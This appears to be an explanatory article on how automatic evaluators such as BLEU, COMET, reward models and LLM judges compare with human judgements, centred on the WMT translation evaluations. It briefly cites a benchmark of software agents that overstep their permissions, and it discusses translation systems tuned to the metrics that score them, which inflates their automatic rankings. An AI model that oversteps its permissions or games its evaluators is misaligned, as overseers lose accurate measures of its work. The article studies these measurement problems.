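# Where automatic evaluators and human judges disagree, and whether the gaps carry over from task to task

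## How machines and people score outputs, and how their agreement is measured

It costs too much to have people judge every translation, summary, chatbot answer and computer program that AI systems produce, so developers leave most of the scoring to automatic evaluators, which are procedures that score or rank outputs without a person judging each one. Some evaluators are formulas that compare two texts. Others are models trained on human ratings, or large language models (LLMs, the kind of model behind chatbots) instructed to grade. Researchers check an evaluator by collecting human judgements of the same outputs and measuring how closely the two sets of scores match. They have done this for translation since the early 2000s, and later for news summaries, conversation, software, images and medical advice, with results ranging from close agreement to no agreement.

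Automatic scores determine which model looks better in a research paper, and often which behaviour a model learns in training, so it matters when they differ from human judgments. How large the gap appears depends a good deal on the measure used, and two correct calculations on the same data can give opposite impressions.

### Scoring one sentence several ways

Suppose two systems translate the German sentence *Der Zug nach Bremen fährt heute nicht*, which a human translator has already translated as "The train to Bremen is not running today." One system outputs "There is no train to Bremen today", which is acceptable. The other outputs "The train to Bremen is now running today", which reverses the meaning.

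A reference-based metric scores an output by its similarity to a human-written answer. BLEU, the classic metric for translation, takes the share of the output's words that also occur in the reference, does the same for runs of two, three and four words, and combines the four shares in a geometric mean, with a penalty for outputs shorter than the reference. For the wrong translation the shares are 7/8, 5/7, 3/6 and 2/5, which gives 0.59. The good translation has no four-word run in common with the reference, so one share is zero, which makes the whole score zero. BLEU's designers meant it for whole test sets, where such accidents partly average out. In its simplest version, ROUGE, the usual metric for summaries, instead takes the share of the reference's words that occur in the output.

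A learned metric is a model trained on past human ratings to predict a quality score. COMET, a common one for translation, takes the source sentence, the output and usually a reference translation, and returns a score. Whether it lowers the score when the output has "now" instead of "not" depends on whether raters marked down similar errors in its training data.

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to rate an output or to choose between two. *JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) tested ten LLMs as judges using four methods: a score from 0 to 100, a label from "very bad" to "very good", the probability of a "yes" when asked if the response is good, and a comparison with a fixed rival answer. The method mattered nearly as much as the choice of model.

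A reward model is trained on human preferences to score outputs. Developers use its scores to train another model or to select among that model's outputs. The scores have no natural unit. Among the reward models in *JuStRank*, some had scores in a range as narrow as −0.1 to 0.4, while others ranged from −3,000 to 5,000, so a score of 2 is meaningful only in comparison with the scores the same model gives to other answers.

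A test suite runs fixed checks. Test suites are mostly used for software, where they run a program and compare its results with the expected ones. For the train sentence, a crude suite might check for the word "Bremen" and at least one of "no", "not" or "cancelled". The good translation would pass and the bad one would fail, but the wrong translation "No problem, the train to Bremen runs today" would also pass.

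| Evaluator | "There is no train to Bremen today" (right) | "The train to Bremen is now running today" (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.00 | 0.59 |
| ROUGE, single words | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| Learned metric | 0.88 | 0.45 |
| LLM judge, 0 to 100 | 95 | 10 |
| Reward model | 2.1 | −0.7 |
| Test suite | pass | fail |

The BLEU and ROUGE scores follow from the formulas, while those for the learned metric, the LLM judge and the reward model are only illustrative.

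### How people give their verdicts

The human panel is the group of people whose judgements serve as the standard, and researchers ask different things of it too. A rating puts a number on one output. The range of the scale can affect how well people and models agree. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had twelve graduate students and six LLMs score the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Pooled over tasks, the people and the models agreed best on 0–5 and worst on 0–10, even though each group's averaged scores were highly reliable on every scale.

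A pairwise preference is a judgement that one of two outputs is better. People don't have to decide what a score of 7 means, but their choice doesn't record whether the better output was any good. The best-known source of these preferences is Chatbot Arena, a public site where users type a request, see answers from two anonymous systems and vote.

The third method is to mark errors. *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) describes the Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) scheme, in which expert annotators highlight each faulty stretch of a translation and give it a category, such as mistranslation or grammar, and a severity, major or minor. A formula, rather than the annotator, then produces the overall score by adding up the errors, weighted mainly by severity. A major error, such as "now" for "not", might take off five points. Methods can also be combined. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) had annotators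 mark errors in two translations side by side, and compared that with marking one translation at a time and with picking the better of the two.

### Agreement on single outputs

Item-level agreement is how well an evaluator matches people on single outputs. When the verdicts are categories (pass or fail, first answer or second), the simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of outputs on which evaluator and person give the same verdict. For example, *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites earlier work that found over 80% raw agreement between LLM judges and people on general chat. Raw agreement is a weak measure because it counts matches that happen by chance, and two people tossing coins would agree half the time.

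Cohen's kappa corrects for that. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, gives the standard formula:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Here Po is the observed agreement, and Pe is the agreement expected if both raters kept their overall rates of each verdict but assigned verdicts independently of each other. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance.

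Suppose an LLM judge and a person each choose between two answers, each picks the first answer half the time, and they agree on 80% of pairs. By chance, they would agree on 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5 of pairs, so Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance agreement, is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

Suppose a person and an automatic judge each grade the same 200 outputs as pass or fail. Each passes 90%, and they agree on 85%. Chance alone would produce agreement of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so κ = (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.17. Kappa is low because the person and the judge each failed 20 outputs but had only five of those in common, when chance would give two. A judge that passed everything would agree with the person 90% of the time but have a kappa of zero.

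Real judges can also have similar raw agreement with experts but different kappas. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) compared two LLM judges' choices between research plans with the majority vote of three experts on 100 samples. GPT-5-Thinking agreed with the experts 75.3% of the time and Gemini-2.5-Pro 73.9%, but their kappas were 0.44 and 0.27. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, cites a dataset with raw agreement of 0.80 and a kappa of 0.59 as an example of one category dominating, but for a two-way choice, evenly split verdicts would give roughly the same kappa at that level of agreement.

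Researchers disagree about what a very low kappa means when one verdict is rare. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of software agents that overstep their permissions, found kappas near or below zero between some LLM judges and people. It attributes most of them to the rarity of violations, because a few disagreements can lower kappa sharply when Pe is close to 1. One remedy is a coefficient that assumes every category is equally likely. James gives the formula for an early one, Bennett's S, which is 0.70 for the pass-or-fail example above, while kappa is 0.17. The higher number is arguably more misleading, since the point of grading is usually to find the bad outputs and that judge missed 15 of 20. A low kappa on rare events can also mean only that the sample had too few of them to measure agreement reliably. In either case, the number of rare cases found and missed is more useful than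 any single coefficient.

For graded scores, researchers mostly report a correlation. Pearson's r measures how nearly the points fall on a straight line when one plots evaluator scores x against human scores y:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages. It runs from −1 to 1. Spearman's ρ is the same calculation on ranks instead of scores. If a person gives four outputs 1, 2, 3 and 4 and an evaluator gives them 10, 20, 30 and 100, r is about 0.89 while ρ is 1, because the order matches perfectly. Kendall's τ also uses only order: it is the share of pairs that both put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders.

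None of these three correlations detects a constant offset between raters. If a person gives 1, 2 and 3 and the judge gives 3, 4 and 5, all three are perfect even though the two never give the same score. The offset is harmless when scores are used only for ranking, but it is a serious problem for anyone who releases every answer that scores 4 or more. The intraclass correlation, which Li and colleagues used, is lower when there is such an offset.

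### The human ceiling

Because people disagree with one another, a machine's agreement with human judges is usually measured against the human ceiling, which is how well one person agrees with the rest of the panel, rather than against perfect agreement. A correlation of 0.6 is therefore poor if the human ceiling is 0.9, but nearly as high as can be expected if the ceiling is 0.62.

*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) compared an LLM judge with five experts in grading the structure of proposed laws on a five-level scale. The judge matched the experts' aggregated grade exactly only 66.7% of the time, but its weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.84. That is within the range for pairs of experts, 0.74 to 0.90. The comparison slightly favours the judge, because it was measured against the aggregated labels, which are steadier than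 the individual labels used to compare experts with each other.

The ceiling can also come out too high. Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, estimated it for many of their 20 datasets by drawing one person's score for each item, comparing those scores with the panel's average or majority, and repeating this 1,000 times. The panel's average includes the person's own score. On one dialogue dataset, Topical Chat, the three annotators hardly agreed (Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure, was 0.08), yet the ceiling for graded scores was 0.56. Three people rating at random would each correlate about 0.58 with an average that includes their own scores, so this ceiling is almost no guide to how well a machine could do.

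Automatic metrics sometimes match human ratings better than other humans do. One person's ratings are noisy, so a more consistent rater can come closer to a panel's average than any of its members. In *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?*, Proietti, Perrella and Navigli (2025) took one set of human ratings as the standard and ranked other human ratings and automatic metrics together by how well they matched it. The best metrics often tied with the humans or beat them. But on one test set, a metric that assesses only fluency tied with a human evaluator at ranking systems, which suggests that the test was too easy to separate good judges of translation from poor ones. A metric can also outrank humans by imitating the habits of the particular raters who set the standard.

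An automatic evaluator can also easily exceed the agreement between humans when most items get the same label. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three experts agreed with each other on 92.6% of annotations, with a kappa of only 0.067, and an LLM pipeline agreed with them on 95.7%. If the experts used the labels at similar rates, their figures imply that they marked about 96% of the items "correct", so a program that always answered "correct" would have done about as well as the pipeline.

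### From single outputs to whole systems

Developers often care less about any single output than about which of two systems is better, so they average each system's scores over a test set. System-level agreement is how well an evaluator's ranking of systems matches the human ranking. It can be very high even when item-level agreement is very low.

A judge can rank systems reliably even when its scores for individual outputs are very noisy. Suppose the true quality of a system's outputs varies with a standard deviation of 1, and a judge adds random noise with a standard deviation of 3. Within each system, the judge's scores then correlate with true quality at only 1/√(1² + 3²), or about 0.32. Suppose also that two systems differ by 0.5 in average quality, and the judge scores 1,000 separate items for each. A single score has a standard deviation of √10, about 3.16, so the average of 1,000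 scores has a standard error of 0.1, and the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 0.14. The true gap is three and a half times that, so the judge will rank the systems wrongly about once in 5,000 tries.

A judge with a different kind of fault might add a constant 1.0 to every score it gives the worse system, perhaps because that system writes long answers and the judge's scores rise with length. The measured gap would then be 0.5 − 1.0 = −0.5, and the worse system would score higher.

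| Items per system | Chance of the right ranking, noise only | Chance of the right ranking, noise plus the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 36% |
| 100 | 87% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 99.98% | 0.02% |

With more items, the noisy judge becomes more likely to pick the better of the two systems, while the biased judge becomes more likely to pick the worse one. The biased judge's error is systematic, meaning that it favours one kind of output every time, so more data does not cancel it. Item-level correlation with true quality barely shows this difference. Pooled over both systems, it is 0.32 for the noisy judge and 0.29 for the biased one.

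Only some biases harm a ranking. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found that most LLM judges favoured whichever answer came first and could also favour longer answers. Showing each pair in both orders largely corrects the bias towards the first answer, but it doesn't remove a preference for length, which helps every system that writes long answers. Gera and colleagues measured favouritism towards particular systems directly, as the average difference between a system's win rate under a judge and its win rate among human voters. Their judges, from 2024, favoured or disfavoured some of the same systems. For example, GPT-4-0613 ranked 27th among human voters, but its median rank among the judges was 38th.

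In *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, Wei and Jia (2021) treated human judgements as unbiased but noisy and metrics as biased but less noisy, and split each metric's errors into bias and noise. BLEU and the human judgements differed on which of two translation systems was better in 14.1% of cases, and bias accounted for 12.7 of those percentage points. Because human judgements are noisy, a metric can be more accurate than a small human study, and Wei and Jia found that some were when there were few human judgements or the two systems were close in quality. Even a perfect metric would not correlate perfectly with human averages, because those averages contain noise.

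Current judges show both patterns. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) used five LLM judges to re-decide 4,000 Chatbot Arena votes among nine systems.

| Judge | Kappa with single votes | Kendall's τ with the human ranking | System pairs reversed, of 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 6 |
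| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 15 |

Every kappa in the table is low by the usual standards, but two of the rankings are nearly right. Han and Kim then asked how many verdicts it takes to determine which of two systems people prefer, using the 23 pairs with a clear human preference. Flash-Lite and Haiku needed only 25 verdicts on 22 of the pairs, while human votes needed 50 or more on eight. Luna did not settle on the human answer for 16 pairs with any number of verdicts up to 100, because its win rate on those pairs was either on the wrong side of one half or too close to it. With only nine systems, τ alone cannot distinguish bias from chance. Noise in individual Arena votes also partly explains the low kappas. Correcting a biased judge requires new human labels, and *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* examines how much a few of them can help.

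### What to ask of a reported gap

Measured agreement between machines and people depends on which people are on the panel. Bavaresco and colleagues found that every LLM they tested correlated better with non-experts than with experts on graded scores, so changing the panel can change the result even when the machine stays the same. Agreement measures only how closely a machine's judgments match that panel's. Haiku matched Arena voters better than the larger Opus did, but this does not make its judgments more correct.

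Agreement can be measured on single answers or on rankings of whole systems, and which level matters depends on how the scores will be used. A kappa of 0.3 on single answers may be good enough for choosing between two systems but useless for deciding which answer a patient sees. Agreement at one level also doesn't reliably predict agreement at the other. Gera and colleagues found that the better judges of single responses were not always better at ranking systems. Even within one level, the choice of formula matters, because there is no clear definition of what it means to emulate human annotators best, as Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024) point out in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics*.

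Similar scores can be at very different distances from the human ceiling. In tests by Bavaresco and colleagues, GPT-4o reached a kappa of 0.72 on whether summaries stuck to the facts, where the ceiling was 0.74. On one set of English-to-German translations, it reached a correlation of 0.63, where the ceiling was 0.81.

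## Machine translation: twenty years of metrics checked against human ratings

Translation has the longest record of comparisons between metrics and people. Since 2006, researchers have run a yearly contest at WMT, now the Conference on Machine Translation. Teams translate the same unseen texts, people judge the translations, and the organisers check how well automatic metrics agree with those judgments. The metrics improved for most of that time. In 2025, however, learned metrics that had recently led the field did worse than BLEU, a formula from 2002, at identifying the better of two systems. This seems to be partly because developers had begun to train translation systems on the metrics' own scores.

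### How BLEU works

Papineni, Roukos and colleagues at IBM published BLEU in 2002. It scores overlap in words and runs of words, as in the train example, and has two safeguards against outputs that would match too easily. If the reference translation is "The minister said on Monday that the talks had failed", one system might output a good paraphrase, "Negotiations have collapsed, the minister said on Monday". Another might output "The minister said on Monday that the talks had succeeded", which is wrong.

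The paraphrase has eight words, and five of them ("the minister said on Monday") are in the reference. Four of its seven two-word sequences (n-grams with n = 2) also match. The first safeguard is that each word in the reference can match only once. Without this rule, all four words of the output "the the the the" would count as matches. With it, only two do, because the reference contains "the" twice.

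The second safeguard is the brevity penalty, BP, which multiplies the geometric mean of the four shares, p₁ to p₄:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

If the output has c words and the reference has r, the brevity penalty (BP) is e^(1 − r/c) when the output is shorter than the reference, and 1 otherwise. Without this penalty, a system could score well by translating only the easy parts. The fragment "said on Monday that" matches the reference perfectly at all four lengths, but it has four words against the reference's ten, so BP cuts its score from 1 to e^(1 − 10/4), or about 0.22.

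| | Paraphrase (right) | "… the talks had succeeded" (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Single words | 5/8 | 9/10 |
| Two-word runs | 4/7 | 8/9 |
| Three-word runs | 3/6 | 7/8 |
| Four-word runs | 2/5 | 6/7 |
| Geometric mean | 0.52 | 0.88 |
| Brevity penalty | 0.78 | 1 |
| BLEU | 0.40 | 0.88 |

The good paraphrase scores less than half as high as the mistranslation. BLEU's original design allowed several references per sentence, which gives a paraphrase more chances to match, but most later test sets have had only one. A system that habitually rewords loses points throughout a test set, so scoring the whole set at once doesn't help it.

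A later formula, chrF, compares runs of up to six characters instead of runs of words. It gives partial credit to an output with "failing" where the reference has "failed", which matters in languages such as Czech, where one word can have many endings. It still gives no credit for shared meaning when the output uses a synonym such as "collapsed".

### Early doubts about the evidence

Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn (2006), in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*, argued that a higher BLEU score was neither necessary nor sufficient for better translation. In a 2005 contest on Arabic-to-English translation, the entry that human judges ranked first came sixth under BLEU. BLEU also underrated Systran, a system built on hand-written rules, relative to statistical systems. Developers at the time often tuned statistical systems to raise BLEU, so this may be an early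 case of the problem that came back in 2025. Callison-Burch and colleagues still thought BLEU was useful for comparing versions of one system, or systems that work in similar ways.

Many studies had found high correlations between BLEU and human scores, but Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, showed that a few very bad systems could produce much of that correlation. Suppose four good systems have human scores of 70, 71, 72 and 73 and metric scores of 32, 30, 33 and 31. Pearson's r is zero, so the metric is useless for choosing among them. If a fifth system is added with a human score of 20 and a metric score of 5, Pearson's r rises to 0.99, although the metric is no better at choosing among the four good systems, which is the choice developers face.

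A gain of one or two BLEU points is often statistically significant but is not a reliable sign of better translation. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* that a lead of 0.87 points on BLEU's 0-to-100 scale gave an 80% chance that the difference in BLEU was statistically significant. The lead had to be 3.0 points for an 80% chance that human judges would find a significant difference in the same direction.

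For *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), Freitag, Foster and colleagues examined the human ratings themselves. They had professional translators mark errors under the MQM scheme in the output of top systems from WMT's 2020 contest, for English to German and Chinese to English, with the whole document in view. The professionals' ranking of the systems differed substantially from WMT's crowdworker ranking, and the professionals clearly preferred human translations to machine ones. Scores from some metrics built on language models matched the professionals' judgments better than the crowdworkers' ratings did. Some of the errors that earlier studies attributed to metrics may therefore have been errors in the crowdworkers' ratings.

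### Metrics that learn from ratings

COMET, which Rei, Stewart and colleagues introduced in 2020, starts from a language model trained on text in about a hundred languages. The model turns the source sentence, the translation and the reference each into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a small network compares the three lists and outputs a score. "Collapsed" and "failed" have similar representations, so a paraphrase need not lose points. Further training on translations that people have already rated adjusts the weights to reduce the squared difference between COMET's scores and the human ratings.

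The widely used 2022 version, COMET22, was trained mainly on ratings that WMT collected from 2017 to 2019. A related metric, COMETKiwi, compares the translation only with the source and needs no reference.

MetricX, from Google, follows the same idea with a larger model. Its 2025 version starts from Gemma 3, an open language model with 12 billion parameters, and is trained on WMT ratings from 2015 to 2023. The ratings include both overall scores and MQM error counts, so training has two stages. The first uses only the overall scores, adjusted for how strict each rater was. The second combines MQM scores with raw overall scores rescaled to MQM's range of 0 to 25, and labels each example with its score type.

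Both metrics can go wrong in ways that BLEU can't. Their training data covers only certain languages and kinds of text, and they can reproduce the preferences of the people who rated it. They are also attractive training targets, because a translation system can easily be scored millions of times to learn what raters are likely to approve of.

### The 2025 results

The WMT25 organisers made the test harder by picking source texts that a model predicted would be difficult, using passages of around a hundred words rather than single sentences, and covering 16 language pairs, several of them new. Lavie and colleagues compared 48 evaluators on the output of about 20 translation systems per pair.

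The human scores came from MQM for two pairs, Japanese to Chinese and English to Korean. For the other 14, annotators used Error Span Annotation (ESA), which is quicker. They highlighted errors and marked each as major or minor, without naming its type, then gave a score from 0 to 100 on a slider. The guidance described 0 as "broken", 33 as "flawed", 66 as "good" and 100 as "perfect".

At system level, Lavie and colleagues used soft pairwise accuracy, a measure that Thompson and colleagues had introduced in 2024. For each pair of systems, it asks how sure the human scores make us that the first system is better, and how sure the evaluator's scores make us. Both answers are p-values, p_human and p_evaluator, and the credit for the pair is

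1 − |p_human − p_evaluator|

Suppose people can hardly tell two systems apart, with a p-value of 0.45, and the evaluator leans slightly the other way, with a p-value of 0.55. A simple count of matching rankings gives this pair zero credit, while this measure gives it 0.90. If people clearly prefer one system (0.01) and the evaluator clearly prefers the other (0.99), the pair gets 0.02. The final score is the average over all pairs.

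The item-level measure is how often the evaluator put two translations of the same passage in the same order as the annotator, or tied them when the annotator did. The table gives averages over the 14 language pairs that had references. Its last column shows the results of the system-level test without systems whose developers may have tuned them to metrics.

| Evaluator | What it is | System level | Item level | System level, without tuned systems |
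|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | LLM judge | 0.849 | 0.489 | 0.840 |
| Claude 4 | LLM judge | 0.833 | 0.352 | 0.834 |
| YiSi-1 | similarity of word meanings to the reference | 0.791 | 0.558 | 0.789 |
| chrF | character overlap | 0.789 | 0.554 | 0.786 |
| BLEU | word overlap | 0.770 | 0.543 | 0.769 |
| MetricX-25 | learned | 0.711 | 0.530 | 0.756 |
| COMET22 | learned | 0.709 | 0.539 | 0.770 |
| Sentinel-cand | learned, sees only the translation | 0.572 | 0.494 | 0.684 |
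| Sentinel-src | learned, sees only the source | 0.509 | 0.193 | 0.495 |

GPT-4.1 agreed most closely with human ratings at system level, but on single passages it did worse than simple formulas. YiSi-1, which did best on single passages, uses a language model to compare word meanings but was not trained on human ratings.

The two "sentinels" are deliberately handicapped metrics that help readers interpret the results. Sentinel-src has no access to the translation, so it rates every system the same, yet it still gets 0.509. An evaluator with no information gets about 0.5 on this scale, so COMET22's 0.709 is less impressive than it looks.

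At item level, the same sentinel ties every pair, so its score of 0.193 is the share of pairs that the annotators tied. An evaluator that ordered every pair by coin toss would get half of the remaining pairs right and score about 0.40. Claude 4 scored below that, although it was nearly the best at ranking systems. This is probably because LLM judges tend to give round numbers. If a judge gives 85 to two translations that a person separated, the pair counts as wrong, and the scoring method cannot break the tie. Over hundreds of passages, such coarse scores still average out to a good ranking of systems. The weak item-level results of LLM judges in 2025 may therefore come partly from how WMT scored them.

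Lavie and colleagues were surprised that the old formulas did so well. They replaced soft pairwise accuracy with a simple count of matching rankings, and the results barely changed. The possible causes they suggest are harder and longer texts, fewer passages, and a wider range of languages and quality. They also tested another possible cause, which had already produced the translation contest's most striking result.

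### The system that won the automatic ranking

The organisers published an automatic ranking in August 2025, before the human judgements were ready. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warned that this ranking might favour systems that use re-ranking. These systems produce many candidate translations and use a metric to choose one. Some choose the candidate with the highest score, while others use minimum Bayes risk decoding, which chooses the candidate most similar to the rest, as measured by the metric. Both methods tend to choose translations that the metric overrates, so a system's score under that metric rises faster than its quality.

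Shy-hunyuan-MT, from the Chinese company Tencent, came first in this automatic ranking for every language pair but one. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) then reported the human evaluation, where it did considerably worse than the top systems. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best overall, winning in 14 language pairs. Shy-hunyuan-MT was still the strongest of the small open models, and human judges put it in the winning group of that category for 10 pairs.

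One system's fall isn't enough to show that tuning was to blame, so Lavie and colleagues repeated their comparison using only systems that were very unlikely to have been tuned to metrics, mostly general-purpose LLMs and public translation services. COMET22 rose from 0.709 to 0.770 while chrF went from 0.789 to 0.786, which shrank COMET22's deficit from 0.080 to 0.016. If COMET were just bad at scoring difficult texts, removing the other systems shouldn't have helped it so much more than it helped chrF.

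The biggest rise, 0.112, was for sentinel-cand, which scores a translation without using the source or the reference. There is little reason to train a system on such a metric, but it learned from WMT ratings, as COMET did, and its scores can depend only on how a translation sounds. Tuning may have moved the systems towards a style that any model trained on those ratings would overrate. If so, it isn't enough to avoid testing a system with the metric used to train it, as Lavie and colleagues advise, because a second metric that learned from the same ratings may make the same errors.

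Without the tuned systems, GPT-4.1 still led COMET22 by 0.070, half of its original lead, so tuning doesn't explain the whole gap. COMET22 was trained mostly on short texts and on fewer languages, which could account for some of the rest. The excluded systems also differed from the others in size and design, so the comparison isn't a controlled experiment. A better test would train the same system with and without the metric and have people compare the translations, as researchers have done with reward models in studies of over-optimisation.

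Besides producing a misleading ranking, the automatic scores helped determine which systems people judged at WMT25, so a good system with low metric scores could have been excluded without anyone noticing.

### Poor references and wrong languages

Reference-based metrics depend on good references, but human translations are no longer reliably the best available. At WMT25, Kocmi and colleagues found human translations in the top group for only six of 15 language pairs.

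Lavie and colleagues compared language pairs where people ranked the reference alone in first place with three where it ranked in the middle of the field or lower: English to Russian, English to Chinese and Czech to German. System-level agreement was 0.163 lower in the second group for YiSi-1 and 0.152 lower for chrF, but only 0.043 lower for COMET22 and 0.030 lower for GPT-4.1, which was given no reference. Several small LLM judges did better in the second group, by as much as 0.2, probably because they handle Russian, Chinese and German well, while the first group included Estonian and Icelandic. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of reference quality from that of language difficulty.

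*REBEAL* (2026) avoids that problem by deliberately damaging only the references. It ranked nine translation systems with clean references and again with seven kinds of damaged ones. Five kinds had little effect. But when the references contained incorrect entities, such as names, chrF reversed 8 of the 36 pairs of systems, and Kendall's τ with the clean ranking fell to 0.56. Two learned metrics, xCOMET-XXL and MetricX-24-XXL, reversed only two or three pairs. When the references were in the wrong language, the learned metrics' rankings shifted, while chrF's barely changed.

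At WMT25, some translation systems also wrote in the wrong language, dialect or script, such as standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic, or Serbian in Latin instead of Cyrillic letters. Annotators gave many of these translations less than 10 out of 100. Lavie and colleagues measured how well each evaluator found such failures using F1, which combines the share of bad translations found with the share of flagged translations that were bad. In Serbian, a second annotator reached 86%, GPT-4.1 74% and Claude 4 73%. In Bhojpuri, a language of India and Nepal, the annotator reached 78%, Claude 4 61% and GPT-4.1 39%.

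Egyptian Arabic was one of two target languages at WMT25 spoken mainly in Africa, and evaluators did poorly on both. The second annotator identified the failed Arabic translations with an F1 of 98%, while the evaluators scored between 76% and 84%. Even these scores overstate the evaluators' ability, because so many translations had failed that flagging every one would give an F1 of 76%. Sentinel-src got the same score without seeing any translations.

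The other language was Maasai, from Kenya. Its annotators often marked a whole passage as one error. Lavie and colleagues average the Maasai results with those for Italian, the other language pair without reference translations. Across the two, GPT-4.1's system-level agreement with human ratings was 0.725. COMETKiwi's was 0.517, hardly better than the 0.501 of the sentinel that ignores the translation. Italian is a well-resourced language, so agreement on Maasai alone may well be lower. On test sets that outside teams built to expose weaknesses, evaluators again agreed poorly with people on languages with little training data.

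### How good were the human ratings?

Two studies from October 2026 raise the question that Freitag and colleagues raised in 2021, this time about the newer annotation methods.

In *Beyond Prompts*, Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026) had three professional linguists mark the errors in 600 English-to-Russian translations from WMT24 and WMT25. They used two of the linguists' annotations as the standard and compared everyone else's with them.

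| Who marked the errors | Share of the experts' errors found | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Third expert | 46.8% | 45.5% |
| Trained non-experts, two translations side by side | 39.3% | 42.8% |
| WMT's own annotators | 12.3% | 20.6% |
| GPT-5.4 with a standard prompt (GEMBA-MQM) | 24.6% | 31.3% |
| Popov and colleagues' best combination of LLMs | 60.3% | 52.1% |

WMT's annotators missed nearly nine in ten of the errors that experts marked, and an ordinary LLM judge found twice as many as they did. Of the errors the annotators did mark, 61.9% matched an expert's. The best combination of LLMs matched the experts better than a third expert did, but Popov and colleagues chose its design using these same translations, so the result is somewhat optimistic. WMT takes its official ESA scores from the slider rather than from the marked errors, so the missed errors don't prove that the scores were wrong. Still,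 when a strong LLM judge and a WMT annotator disagree about a Russian translation, one can't assume that the annotator is right.

Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, are less optimistic about LLMs. They compared four LLMs with human annotators on MQM annotations from WMT23, for English to German and Chinese to English. People mostly agreed better with one another than with the models, though all the agreement was low. When two people marked errors in the same text, the spans they marked overlapped with an F1 of 0.51, compared with 0.39 to 0.44 for the models.

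The gap was widest for minor errors, with an F1 of 0.33 between people and 0.12 to 0.17 between models and people. On major errors, two of the models nearly matched the F1 of 0.45 between people. As translation systems improve, they make fewer major errors, so comparisons between the best systems increasingly depend on minor errors, where LLM judges are weakest. The four models were mostly from 2025, and three ran with step-by-step reasoning off or set to low, so stronger judges may do better.

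### What changed in 2026

For its next contest, WMT (2026) planned to have people judge every system except broken ones and to publish no preliminary automatic ranking. It also switched to contrastive ESA, which shows annotators several translations of the same text at once and should make small differences easier to notice. In its call for automatic evaluators, WMT (2026) announced that the references would be machine translations that people had corrected, or that a program had generated and selected, instead of translations from scratch.

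Machine Translate's *WMT26* lists the October 2026 conference programme, which includes findings papers on the translation systems and on the evaluators. Kocmi and colleagues subtitled the first *Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale*, and Lavie and colleagues subtitled the second *Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators*. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report from Tencent's translation team, reproduces some of the evaluators' scores, averaged over eight language pairs.

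| Evaluator | System level, 2025 | System level, 2026 | Item level, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best general LLM judge shown | 0.849 (GPT-4.1) | 0.924 (Gemini 3.6 Flash) | 0.736 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.890 | 0.601 |
| BERTScore (similarity of word meanings) | 0.770 | 0.858 | 0.496 |
| COMET22 | 0.709 | 0.862 | 0.610 |
| COMETKiwi | 0.526 | 0.724 | 0.426 |

The order at system level was the same as in 2025, with LLM judges first, then chrF, then COMET22, but the differences were smaller. COMET22 trailed chrF by 0.028, compared with 0.080 the year before. Every evaluator in the table scored higher than in 2025, including COMET22, which is the same model in both years, so better evaluators can't explain the whole rise. One possible reason is that people also judged the weak systems this time, and those are easy to rank, like the terrible system in the Pearson's r example above.

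At item level, the best LLM judges were well ahead of chrF, which had beaten them in 2025. However, WMT had also changed the measure to a correlation between differences in scores, so a judge is penalized little for giving two similar translations the same round number. If ties held LLM judges back in 2025, the new measure could explain much of their recovery, although the judges were also newer and stronger.

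An LLM judge can also do worse than chrF, as one that used Llama 3.3, an older open model, did when it got only 0.510 at item level. But small models can do well with the right prompt. In *CompactQE*, Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues had open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters produce a score, a list of errors and a corrected translation in a single pass. At system level, the models' scores agreed with human ratings better than traditional learned metrics did.

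Tencent now scores its own translations with an LLM judge called TransRubric, which checks each translation against a list of possible errors. Running on Gemini 3.6 Flash, it averaged 0.832 over the two levels on the WMT26 data. Gemini alone averaged 0.830, so the list of errors barely raised the score.

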